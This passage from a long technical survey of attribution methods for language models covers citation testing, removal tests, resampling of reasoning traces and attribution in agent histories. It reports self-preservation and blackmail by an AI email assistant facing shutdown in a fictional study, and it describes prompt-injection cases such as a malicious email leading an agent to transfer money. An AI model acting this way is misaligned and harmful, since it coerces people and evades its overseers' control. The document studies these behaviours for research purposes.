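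Nine of eleven commercial models each named only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. Claude Opus 5.5 named 10% and GPT-6.1-sol named 17%. GPT-5.5 named 55%, but it also named 23% of the non-influential suggestions.

Zhou and colleagues applied their training method, CREDIT, to four downloadable models. It keeps each model's own reasoning and answers but replaces the final statement with one that matches the result of the removal test.

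| | Omissions before | Omissions after | False attributions before | False attributions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 14% | 1% | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 6% | 21% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66% | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56% | 19% | 19% | 12% |

Some of this success is easy to achieve, because models rarely give a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. A simple rule that names the suggestion whenever the answer matches it therefore also does well. Answers that agree with the suggestion are a harder test, because the rule does no better than chance on them. On these answers, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on influential and non-influential cases) from 0.49 to 0.77, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

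The training data covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. For Qwen3-8B, balanced accuracy also rose on two kinds of information that were not in the training data, from 0.51 to 0.75 for labels attached to the question and from 0.68 to 0.79 for claims of expertise. With different wording, these gains shrank to 0.04 and 0.08. Accuracy barely improved for notes in the system prompt, the developer's instructions to the model. Training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at reporting the influence of tool outputs, with balanced accuracy falling from 0.72 to 0.53.

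Two results are closer to the lawyer's situation. On science questions with passages that argue for a wrong answer, balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. With two conflicting pieces of information, it rose from 0.64 to 0.75, but the trained Qwen models named another AI's answer in only 8% to 9% of the cases where it influenced them.

All these prompts were short, and the questions had short answers. Like leave-one-out, the removal test misses repeated information. If two clauses each suffice for "60 days", removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so the test would count "none" as the correct report.

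### Citations from longer inputs

Input length affects how well citations support a model's claims. Besides the declines in L-CiteEval, Tang and colleagues found that giving models only the 32 passages most relevant to the question greatly improved their citations but made their answers slightly worse. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that answers also got worse with length when models could find all the evidence, with losses of 13.9% to 85%. The paper suggests asking the model to recite the evidence before it answers. The recited evidence can then influence the answer, and a program can check whether the quotation appears in the document.

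But models don't always quote accurately. In *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026), a model spliced together 6% of its quotations when it reported one relationship and 15% when it reported four to seven. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) found that models reliably identified the right document but often missed the exact passage. None of these studies tested whether a model's reliance on the text it cites changes with input length.

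### Testing a model's citation

Asking the model takes little compute, and the answer is easy to read. The model can also cite several passages together, and training can make its reports more accurate. But a citation is itself a model output, and the model may have produced it because a name matched or because training rewarded citations. Zhou and colleagues warn that training on their labels could also teach a model to hide what influenced it.

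The lawyer can test the citation by running the model twice more, once without the cited clauses and once with only those clauses. If "60 days" becomes unlikely in the first run and stays likely in the second, the citation has passed the test that SelfCite uses to reward citations. If the answer stays likely without the cited clauses, the lawyer can ask the question without the contract to check whether the model needed it. If it did, other clauses must also support the answer, and the lawyer can ask the model to cite again from the remaining text.

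## Explaining long reasoning traces and agent histories

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and AI agents also build up a history of messages, tool calls and results. By the time the model answers the lawyer, it may have written thousands of tokens about the contract. Deleting the schedule at that point might have little effect on the answer, because the model's notes still give the period as 60 days.

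A contract given as input stays the same whatever the model writes, but changing an early sentence in the model's reasoning would probably change the sentences after it. An early sentence can affect the answer directly, when the model attends to it while answering, or indirectly, by changing the text in between.

### Direct and total effect

Suppose the model's reasoning has three steps:

1. "The question is about spare parts, so I should check the schedules."
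2. "Schedule 3 shortens the notice period to 60 days."
3. "The buyer must therefore give 60 days' notice."

Leave-one-out measures the direct effect of step 1, which is how much the answer's probability falls when step 1 is removed but steps 2 and 3 stay. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.98, the direct effect is 0.01.

The total effect includes the change in what the model writes next. Suppose that after step 1 the model turns to Schedule 3 in 95% of runs, and otherwise to clause 14.2, which leads it to answer "90 days". If it begins with a different sentence, it turns to Schedule 3 in 30% of runs. The probability of "60 days" is then 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94 with step 1 and 0.30 × 0.98 = 0.29 without it, so the total effect is 0.65.

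In general, if s is the step and c is the text that follows it, the probability of the answer O is

$$p(O\mid s)=\sum_c p(c\mid s)\,p(O\mid s,c).$$

Deleting s while keeping the later text c changes only the last factor, and only for that c. The total effect of s also includes the change in p(c | s).

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gives evidence that a model needed its reasoning steps to reach an answer. Its accuracy was 0.14 when it had to answer after two steps, 0.27 after three and 0.56 at the end. But when the model received a finished chain of reasoning, it mostly copied the stated answer without retracing the steps.

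Editing a reasoning step can affect the answer more than deleting it. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026), editing a step flipped the answer in 88% of 873 cases. A deleted fact may still appear in other sentences, whereas an edit adds a competing fact to the trace.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) deletes as many reasoning steps as possible while the model still answers math problems correctly. It first removes steps that state the answer, along with everything after the point where the model has enough to answer. Using gradients to choose which of the remaining steps to delete leaves 18% to 31% of them on average. Deleting them in random order leaves only slightly more, 22% to 33%. Many different selections of steps therefore seem to be enough, so finding one doesn't show that the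 model relied on those steps.

### Resampling

To measure a total effect, researchers let the model write the rest of the trace again. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, do this for each sentence in turn:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model finish it 100 times.
2. Cut the trace just after the sentence and let the model finish it 100 times.
3. From the first set, discard the runs in which the model wrote a similar sentence in the same place.
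4. Compare the final answers in the two sets, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The runs that start just after one sentence also start just before the next, so each sentence needs only 100 new runs.

Bogdan and colleagues tested this on a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. They chose ten math problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and used one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. If each new run is on average half as long as the original trace, the model must write about 30 million tokens to explain one trace. For leave-one-out on the same sentences, it would read about 600,000 tokens, and reading is faster than writing because the model can process many tokens at once. A trace ten times as long would take about 3 billion tokens to explain, because it has ten times as many sentences and each new run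 is ten times as long.

By this measure, the most important sentences set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work. An older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once, gives the highest scores to calculations. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first headed for the wrong answer, 20. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of runs that reached the right answer, 19, rose sharply. The older test missed this sentence because the model had not yet done the conversion and could not answer correctly if interrupted there.

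With 100 runs per sentence, small effects are hard to distinguish from noise. The similarity threshold discards about half of the runs in the first set, so if the model is right about half the time, the difference in accuracy between the two sets has a standard error of about 0.09. Differences below about 0.17 could then be due to chance.

Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to a sentence while keeping the later words fixed, to measure its direct effect on each later sentence. These direct effects had an average rank correlation of only 0.20 with the resampling scores, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Noise lowers these figures, but we would also expect a low correlation if much of a sentence's influence is indirect. Pruning attention links in a finished trace also leaves the words unchanged, so it can't reveal this indirect influence.

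Limiting the length of the new runs saves computation, but success can then rise suddenly just because the remaining work has become short enough to fit the limit. This can look like a breakthrough in the reasoning. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) cut 178 traces at various points and allowed 1,024 more tokens of reasoning each time, then compared each cut trace with a fresh start that had the same total number of tokens. Only one of the 178 traces still contained a clear breakthrough, although in 84 of them the model had not reliably solved the problem.

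### Ideas that come back

If the model doesn't write "I should check the schedules" in step 1, it may write it in step 4. Resampling step 1 then shows little effect, even if the model could not have found the answer without the idea. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample until the idea stays out of the trace, count the attempts this takes, and compare the final answers with and without the idea.

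One study used a fictional scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. In the traces studied, the assistant blackmails the executive. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

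The planning result is less informative than it looks, because a model that is going to send a threatening email will usually mention it somewhere in its reasoning. Keeping only the traces without such a plan therefore also selects traces that were already likely to end in a different action. The self-preservation result is harder to dismiss, but Macar and colleagues don't treat it as definitive, because a motive could influence the model without appearing in the text.

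They also found that sentences written by hand, or copied from another trace, had little effect when inserted into the reasoning. The model often ignored or quickly overrode inserted text that didn't fit. When the model itself had produced a sentence with the intended meaning at that point, the effect was much larger, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. A test that inserts a handwritten sentence may therefore understate how much the model depends on its reasoning.

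### Following an input through the reasoning

The lawyer cares more about the effect of the contract than the effect of the model's notes. Macar and colleagues studied how one piece of input affected the model's reasoning, using multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." For each of 40 questions, they chose a trace in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the beginning of this trace into a prompt without the hint, had the model complete the trace 100 times, and repeated this with longer and longer portions of the trace.

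The share of hinted answers mostly rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Some rise was inevitable because only traces that ended in the hinted answer were selected. The gradual rise suggests that the hint influenced many small choices. One may have been whether to reconsider, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

The lawyer could do the same with the schedule by copying the model's reasoning into a prompt that contains the contract without the schedule. If the model still answers "60 days", the copied reasoning is enough to preserve the schedule's influence on the answer. To measure the schedule's total effect, the lawyer would have to remove it and let the model reason again from the start.

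### The first token

Keeping the later text fixed doesn't always hide the influence of an early token. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied the first reasoning token in three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Traces that start with "Okay" or "Alright" tend to be much longer than those that start with "To" or "First". The researchers replaced only this token, kept the next 199 tokens, and let the model continue.

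| Grade-school math problems | Tokens remaining, original start | After changing the first token to "To" | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 1,461 | 419 | 88.6% | 86.3% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 1,019 | 483 | 94.8% | 93.7% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 1,348 | 683 | 89.0% | 86.6% |

The opposite change made the reasoning longer. Since accuracy fell only slightly, the edit doesn't seem to have simply disrupted the model.

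To find out how the first token has this effect, Liu and colleagues compared the model's next-token predictions under different first tokens. The most sensitive 10% of positions accounted for 69% to 82% of the difference. Blocking attention from sensitive positions to the first token shrank the gap in length between traces starting with "First" and "Okay" by 51% to 96%. Blocking it at every third position shrank the gap less, though it affected more positions. The rest of the gap may come from the text in between, or from the model's internal representations of that text, which also depend on the first token.

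"Okay" contains no information about the problem, so a reader is unlikely to pick it as an important part of the reasoning. However, the study measured how the word affected the reasoning's length and did not measure whether it changed the model's answer. The effect was also weaker for programming, where changing "Okay" or "Alright" shortened the remaining reasoning by only 5% to 13%.

### Scoring segments with gradients

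Resampling takes too much computation for thousands of traces. Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, instead use integrated gradients to score each token's influence on the correct answer. They split the trace into segments at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", then compute two numbers for each segment of N tokens with scores g₁ to g_N:

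$$\text{strength}=\frac{\sum_n |g_n|}{\sqrt N},\qquad \text{consistency}=\frac{\left|\sum_n g_n\right|}{\sum_n |g_n|}.$$

A segment with token scores of 0.4, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 has a strength of 0.8/2 = 0.4 and a consistency of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Wang and colleagues consider a segment important if its strength is high and its consistency is moderate. They think mixed positive and negative scores suggest that the model is weighing possibilities, while very high consistency often marks a superficial remark.

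Between 30% and 40% of the segments accounted for 80% of the total strength. Part of this concentration comes from segment length, because a segment four times as long would have twice the strength even if every token had the same score.

Wang and colleagues argue that integrated gradients capture indirect influence, which leave-one-out misses. This is true of influence that passes through the model's internal representations of later tokens. But the method keeps the words of the trace fixed, so its scores can't show whether a different early segment would have led to a different line of reasoning.

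The scores seem useful for training. Wang and colleagues trained models on traces but had them learn only from the important segments. In the most favorable case, average accuracy was 46.9%, compared with 44.8% for training on whole traces and 45.1% for training on random segments. Answers were also 18% shorter than after training on whole traces. When the model sampled its answers at random, as models usually do in everyday use, the accuracy gain over whole traces was only 0.8 points.

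### Agent histories

An agent's history mixes the model's own text with outside material such as emails, web pages and tool results. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,351 such histories, each ending in a behavior to be explained. In 409 of them the agent takes an action that serves the user's task, in 532 it takes an unsafe action, and in 410 it refuses. Each score applies to a whole message, a stored memory, or a tool call together with its result.

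A language model marked one main cause in each history. For some unsafe actions, it also marked the steps through which an attack developed and those that carried it out. A program checked the order of the labels, another model reviewed their meaning, and Chen and colleagues report human review. But the labels come from reading the histories, not from removing the supposed cause and rerunning the agent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some histories have other plausible explanations.

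Leave-one-out attribution ranked the marked cause first in 54% of histories. Incremental attribution, which reveals the history one part at a time and scores each part by how much it raises the log-probability of the final behavior, did so in 37%. Always choosing the part immediately before the behavior would have been right in 38%.

| Marked cause ranked first | Incremental, cause one step back | Incremental, two or more steps back | Leave-one-out, cause one step back | Leave-one-out, two or more steps back |
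|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions for the user's task | 100% | 47% | 100% | 12% |
| Unsafe actions | 41% | 30% | 85% | 37% |
| Refusals | 18% | 13% | 95% | 45% |
| All behaviors | 45% | 32% | 92% | 30% |

Leave-one-out's lead comes entirely from histories in which the cause immediately precedes the behavior. The two scores of 100% mean little, because those histories had only two parts to choose from. Its steep decline on other histories is expected, because it measures direct effects. Suppose an agent reads an email with a malicious instruction, writes that it will transfer the money, and then makes the transfer. If the email is removed, the stated plan still makes the transfer likely, so leave-one-out gives the email a low score.

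Leave-one-out's three highest-ranked parts also included 64% to 90% of the steps that carried out an attack, depending on the source of the histories, but only 21% to 29% of the steps that led up to it.

Replaying the run can measure the total effect. For agents that search for information, *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from the search results at one step and lets the agent continue from there. It concludes that a document's usefulness in a static test doesn't predict its effect on the run. Replaying requires the agent's tools to work as they did the first time, which is easier in a test environment than with a real bank account. If the agent samples its text at random, two replays can differ even when nothing has been deleted, so each deletion needs several replays.

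### Finding the failing step

When several agents fail at a shared task, developers want to know which agent went wrong and when. Failure attribution is the search for the decisive error, the earliest mistake that led to the failure. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards through the log from the final result. It links steps where one agent hands work to another, or where the same number, name or quotation reappears. A language model then reads the linked steps in detail, along with a short overview of the whole run, and identifies the decisive error.

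CoLFA found the exact step in 45% to 47% of the 184 failed runs in Who&When, depending on the language model. On LongRCA, whose 1,140 runs average 156 steps, it found the exact step in 22% to 24% of runs and came within five steps in 33% to 36%. Length may not explain the whole difference, because the model received the correct answer to the task only on Who&When. When given the complete log with the same instructions, the model found the exact step in 18% to 19% of the LongRCA runs and used more than twice as many tokens.

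Naming the responsible agent is easier than naming the responsible step. CoLFA named the right agent in about 52% of the LongRCA runs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in one run, so a method can name the right agent but the wrong step. *RecordRoute* (2026) also identifies the type of error.

Finding who made a mistake is different from finding what caused the output. If one agent misreads the schedule as 30 days and another corrects it, the first agent's error does not affect the answer. *MASIF* (2026) studies such errors in successful runs as well as failed ones. A step can also cause the output without being a mistake, as when an agent correctly reads 60 days from the schedule. Deciding whether a step was a mistake requires a standard of correct behavior, such as the agent's instructions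 and the information it had at the time, while computing attribution scores does not.

Calling an error decisive is still partly a causal claim, because it implies that correcting the error would have prevented the failure. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested this by correcting the error and rerunning the agents. Such a test would also need reruns without the correction, because agents that failed once may succeed by chance on a second attempt.

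## Whether the explanations are faithful

Each of the common tests of attribution methods can favor a method for reasons other than faithfulness.

### What removal tests reward

A simple removal test deletes the highest-scored passage and measures how far the answer's log-probability falls. Exact leave-one-out always does best on this test because it ranks passages by that same drop, which is why Cohen-Wang and colleagues call it an "oracle." The LDS similarly favors CONTEXTCITE.

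Removing passages is the right test for a score that is only meant to predict what happens when someone removes a passage. Treating a good result as evidence of how the model reached its answer is circular. In the *Andor* example, deleting either passage alone changes nothing, so a method that ranks both passages highest would score zero, as would a method that ranks irrelevant text highest.

An explanation method can also score well on a removal test by optimizing for it. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared LIME, integrated gradients and other methods with random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the set with the best test result. Every method had the same amount of computation, on six text classification datasets. Only one consistently beat random search, and it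 also searched for sets that do well on the test, but more efficiently. It improved on the second-best method by up to 5.4 points for sufficiency and 17 points for necessity.

Results from many comparisons can also depend on a single choice of test. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that its method won all 40 comparisons, across two measures, two models, two datasets and five underlying attribution methods. All 40 replaced the highest-scored sentences with end-of-sequence markers, so if models respond oddly to these markers, every comparison is affected.

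Some tests weaken each token in proportion to its score instead of deleting the few highest-scoring tokens. The amount of information removed then depends on whether a method spreads its scores evenly or gives high scores to only a few tokens, so comparisons between methods partly measure how much was removed. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adjusts the results for how much information each method is expected to remove.

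### Inputs unlike the training data

Removal tests assume that the model processes the altered text much as it would the original. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues gave the classic reason to doubt this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Replacing a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with a constant color reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%. New copies of the classifier, trained on photographs altered in the same way, reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels evidently still contained most of the information needed to classify the photographs, but the original classifier had never learned to use such images.

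Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the highest-scored pixels from all the training and test images, training a new model, and measuring its accuracy. By this test, plain gradients and integrated gradients were no better than random scores.

But retraining changes what is being tested, because the new model is not the one that produced the explanation. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) argues that the test measures a different kind of attribution.

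In one example, Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model to 16 numbers, of which only four contained information about the correct answer. All 16 also contained the same random disturbance in different proportions, and the best linear fit uses the 12 uninformative numbers to cancel it out. When they removed those 12 first, the original model's accuracy soon fell, while retrained models did well until they began removing the four informative numbers. Hooker and colleagues conclude that removal without retraining is misleading, but here it correctly showed that the original model relied on the 12 uninformative numbers.

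Hase and colleagues similarly argue that an explanation made by replacing part of the input can partly reflect accidents of training, when users expect it to reflect what the model learned. Suppose that developers train a model to classify single words as positive or negative, and a researcher then replaces a word with a mask token. The training data never contained that token, so the model's response to it depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers that training started from. The replacement is still clearly the cause of any drop in that particular model's confidence.

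Their remedy adds a second copy of each training example with most of its words masked. This made the models much more robust to masked text and lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average. Because the remedy changes the training data, it helps developers but not a lawyer who uses a finished model.

The problem is more serious for a long contract when more of the text is missing. Ordinary documents have gaps and omissions, so a contract without one clause is probably not very unusual input for a language model. CONTEXTCITE deletes half the passages at a time, which leaves a much less natural text. Replacing passages instead of deleting them also has drawbacks. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) explains that a fixed filler, such as a padding token, can also be unlike anything in the training data. Replacement text sampled to fit the rest of the document looks natural, but it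 may restore the missing fact. If the contract's summary mentions 60 days, a replacement schedule sampled to match it will probably mention 60 days too.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that removing too much can also make the model refuse to answer. Refusals can lower v(∅), the probability of the answer with no passages at all. Suppose a model asked about a missing contract requests the document 90% of the time and otherwise guesses "60 days" half the time. Then v(∅) is 0.05, but it would be 0.5 if the model had to guess. The lawyer would get a better estimate by substituting a similar contract with no notice period, although the model might still decline to guess.

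Another approach is to change what the text says while keeping it natural. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a model to write such edits and finds that they stay close to ordinary text, even for models trained to follow instructions. In the contract, one could change the schedule's 60 days to 45. If the answer changes to 45, the model uses the schedule. But an edit adds a new fact as well as removing an old one, so it measures something different from deletion.

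### Training a model on the test's inputs

Hase and colleagues' remedy can also be part of a model's original training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make it part of the definition of faithfulness, which for them has two conditions:

1. Agreement: the scores predict the effect of an intervention, such as masking a token, to within a set tolerance.
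2. Validity: the developers trained the model on inputs altered in that way.

By this definition, most removal methods fail on validity. Gradients often fail on agreement because they measure the effect of tiny changes rather than the effect of removing a word.

The researchers, at the company Guide Labs, built an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model called Steerling-8B to meet these conditions. The model is trained to restore text in which a random share of the tokens has been replaced by a mask token, so it learns to treat a mask as a position that contains no information. To score input tokens, the researchers use integrated gradients with the mask as the baseline.

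Steerling-8B also passes its predictions through a layer of named concepts. The score of each output token is an exact sum of contributions from these concepts, other learned features and a remainder, so the contributions attributed to concepts match the model's computation by construction. This layer makes up 4% of the model's parameters, and its effect on performance did not grow as the researchers increased training compute a thousandfold. On benchmarks, the model came within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

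These results provide little evidence about input attribution, because the paper's four interpretability measures all concern the concepts. Validity is also incomplete for the input scores, because integrated gradients use blends of the mask and the real token, and the model is trained only on the two separately.

Even with a familiar baseline, attribution scores can disagree with the effect of removing a token. In the earlier saturation example with two copies of "sixty", integrated gradients give each copy 1.99, but removing either one lowers the output by only 0.03. Each score is more than 60 times the actual effect, and changing the training data would not fix this if the model still treated the copies as interchangeable.

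### Planted evidence and human judgement

Planting evidence avoids some of these problems because the tester knows the cause in advance. But the planted cause is usually obvious. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a successful malicious instruction a "strong feature" of the input, meaning it has a large effect on the output. In the TracLLM tests, keep-one did as well as the full search when each planted instruction was enough by itself to produce the output. Finding such an instruction is useful for security but much easier than finding that the model misread a clause on price reviews.

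Human agreement, as in the clinicians' review of the Masked Sampling Procedure, measures only plausibility. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that a convincing but unfaithful explanation can give users unjustified confidence in a model's answer. Sun treats usefulness as separate from faithfulness and plausibility, because even a readable and accurate explanation may not help someone make a better decision.

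### Which of two documents the model used

Sun's thesis, submitted in July 2026, also reprints the tests by Sun and colleagues. Some of these plant less obvious evidence by giving the model two ordinary-looking documents that contradict each other. In one example, the question is where the Welsh football club Newport County has its headquarters. One document says Ankara, the other says Calgary, and without either document the model answers "Newport". Sun and colleagues kept only questions where the documents contradict the model's answer from memory, so if the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the first document.

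They tested four ways of scoring tokens:

- Feature ablation replaces one token at a time with a padding token, a form of leave-one-out.
- Integrated gradients use a baseline of padding tokens.
- The attention method reads the weights of one influential head in the last layer.
- MechLight, their own method, finds the head in any layer that most raises the given answer's logit relative to the other candidate, then reads that head's attention weights.

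Sun and colleagues checked whether each method ranked tokens from the document the model had used above tokens from the other document. MechLight did best overall, and feature ablation came second. For integrated gradients and attention, the differences were mostly close to zero.

They also trained a small classifier that took the five highest scores in each document and guessed which document the model had used. Scores from MechLight, the best method, removed only 24.9% of the uncertainty about which document it was, and scores from feature ablation removed 17.9%.

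These results are poor for an easy task. The two documents give different answers, so anyone can tell which one the model used by searching them for "Ankara". MechLight's lead is also less impressive because the method uses the model's answer to choose its head. Bad results on this test are a serious problem, even though good results would be only weak evidence of faithfulness.

The errors also depended on position. On the longer texts, feature ablation and integrated gradients tended to favor the second document, which is closer to the question, even when the model had used the first. Attention and MechLight tended to favor the first document. These patterns persisted when Sun and colleagues swapped the documents. A bias in the model can't fully explain them, because all four methods ran on the same models and inputs but didn't favor the same document.

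Sun and colleagues also ran ordinary removal tests on two of the models. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on short and longer texts, with one document and with two. In three of these four cases, MechLight ranked last when they masked the top tokens and first when they kept only the top tokens, so the choice of test could make it look like the least or the most faithful method. The differences were mostly small. Only the rankings are informative, because some of the reported falls in log-probability exceed 1,600, which is far too large for a short answer.

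### Knowledge the model already has

When a model knows a fact from training, removing a passage that states it does not remove the knowledge from the model's weights. Trinh and colleagues distinguish between whether the text of a passage contributed to an answer and whether the knowledge in it did. In their example, a passage correctly says that a certain command works in version 1 of pandas, a data-analysis library. If the model already knows this, removing the passage changes little, so the passage gets a low score. A system that discards low-scoring passages could then lose the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

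Trinh and colleagues controlled what the models knew by fine-tuning them on a collection of cybersecurity texts. Their test has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six passages of about 500 tokens, three from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts withheld from fine-tuning. GPT-4o helped select relevant passages and joined them into one continuous document. When the models answered without any passages, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

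They then scored the same passages with the base and fine-tuned versions and compared the rankings. The measure of overlap is

$$\sum_{d\ge 1}\frac{1}{2^d}\cdot\frac{\text{number of passages in both top-}d\text{ lists}}{d},$$

which gives half the weight to whether the two versions agree on the top passage.

| Overlap between base and fine-tuned rankings | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
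| CONTEXTCITE | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Two random orderings of six passages would have an average overlap of 0.31 to 0.33, depending on how the calculation treats the end of the list. On the two smaller models, the rankings therefore agreed only slightly more than they would by chance. Scores from CONTEXTCITE, AttriBoT and TracLLM also tended to fall after fine-tuning. TokenShapley compares the model's internal representations of the answer and the passages. Its scores changed only slightly, but its rankings changed about as much as those of the other methods.

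Fine-tuning may not be the only reason for the low overlap. GPT-4o selected all six passages for relevance, so several may have had similar effects, and small differences could reorder them. Fine-tuning on unrelated texts, or running CONTEXTCITE twice on the same model with different random ablations, would show how much the rankings change for other reasons. Trinh and colleagues report no such control.

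Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish passages seen in fine-tuning from withheld ones. All four methods had an AUC of about 0.5, the same as random guessing. The researchers conclude that the methods can't distinguish knowledge in the weights from knowledge in the input.

But the test's design makes this result hard to avoid. The test uses questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without any passages and the base model doesn't. Because the fine-tuned model needs neither kind of passage to answer them, methods based on removal are unlikely to score the withheld passages higher.

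The strongest objection to the whole study is that a low score may be faithful. If the fine-tuned model would give the same answer without a passage, its answer doesn't depend on that passage, so a score meant to measure dependence should be low. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had already described this behavior and consider it intended, though perhaps unintuitive for users. Trinh and colleagues want a passage to keep its high score even when the model already knows the fact. That would help readers find supporting evidence, but the score would be closer to measuring whether a passage supports the answer than whether it caused the answer.

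Low scores are still hard to interpret despite the objection. The passage may be irrelevant, or the model may already know what it says. The model may also have read the fact from the passage even though it could have recalled it. Editing the passage helps distinguish these cases. If changing 60 days to 45 in the schedule changes the answer, the model probably read the original figure there too, although it might attend more to a surprising figure than to an expected one.

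### How much the passages helped

Trinh and colleagues also measured whether each method's top passages led the base model to correct answers. Write A for accuracy with all six passages, A₀ for accuracy with none, A₊ with only the top passages and A₋ with the top passages removed. They calculate

$$\text{utility}=\frac{A_+-A_0}{A-A_0},\qquad \text{removal impact}=\frac{A-A_-}{A-A_0},$$

and combine the two by taking the square root of their product.

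Both measures divide by the gain from having the passages, A − A₀, which the paper doesn't report, but the results suggest it was very small. On Llama 3 8B, every value for CONTEXTCITE, AttriBoT and TracLLM is a multiple of one eighth, such as 0.25, 0.38 or 0.75, as we would expect if the passages produced a net gain of eight correct answers. The values for Qwen3-8B all fit multiples of 1/43, which suggests a net gain of 43. If Trinh and colleagues used all 1,987 questions, the six passages would have raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points on Llama 3 8B and 2.2 on Qwen3-8B. With one top passage on Llama 3 8B, TracLLM has a removal impact of 0.75 and CONTEXTCITE 0.38, a difference of perhaps three questions.

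TracLLM had the best combined score in seven of nine comparisons. Trinh and colleagues present this score as a complement to probability-based tests, which favor methods that resemble them. But the combined score is also calculated by removing passages or keeping only the top ones, and TracLLM rates a passage by the effect of keeping only that passage or of removing it, whichever is larger. The score's design therefore seems to favor TracLLM.

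### Agreement between methods

Trinh and colleagues also ran the four methods on ordinary question-answering datasets. On HotpotQA, they removed the five highest-scored passages and measured how much the answer's log-probability fell.

| Fall in log-probability on HotpotQA | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONTEXTCITE | 86.8 | 92.2 | 40.1 |
| AttriBoT | 31.8 | 126.4 | 38.2 |
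| TracLLM | 32.6 | 125.5 | 38.5 |
| TokenShapley | 4.1 | 16.7 | 5.5 |

AttriBoT and TracLLM had nearly the same results on all three models, and CONTEXTCITE was close to both on Qwen3-32B. These similar results suggest that the passages each method chose mattered about equally, though they don't prove that the methods chose the same passages. TokenShapley, which doesn't measure the output's probability, did much worse throughout.

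CONTEXTCITE's large lead on Llama 3 8B is harder to explain. It also led when only the top passage was removed, with a fall of 41.7 compared with 23.3 for AttriBoT. No method can beat exact leave-one-out on that test if all the methods score the same passages for the same answer. Either AttriBoT's approximation of leave-one-out was inaccurate here, or the methods ran on different passages or answers. In either case, a ranking of methods from a single model would be unreliable.

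On longer inputs, methods conflict most when the evidence is repeated. In the tests with five copies of a planted instruction, keep-one, TracLLM and AttnTrace selected almost exclusively planted passages, but few of the passages that leave-one-out and gradients selected were planted. Leave-one-out's scores are correct in the sense that no single copy was necessary. A user who knows that the text contains repetition can therefore predict some of these conflicts. The opposite position biases in the two-document tests are more worrying, because only one of the two documents contained the model's answer.

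Model size and input length limit what all of these comparisons can show.

| Evidence | Models | Typical input |
|---|---|---|
| Two-document tests | 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | Up to about 350 tokens |
| Base and fine-tuned rankings | 8 and 32 billion parameters | About 3,000 tokens |
| Five planted instructions | 8 billion parameters | About 15,000 tokens |

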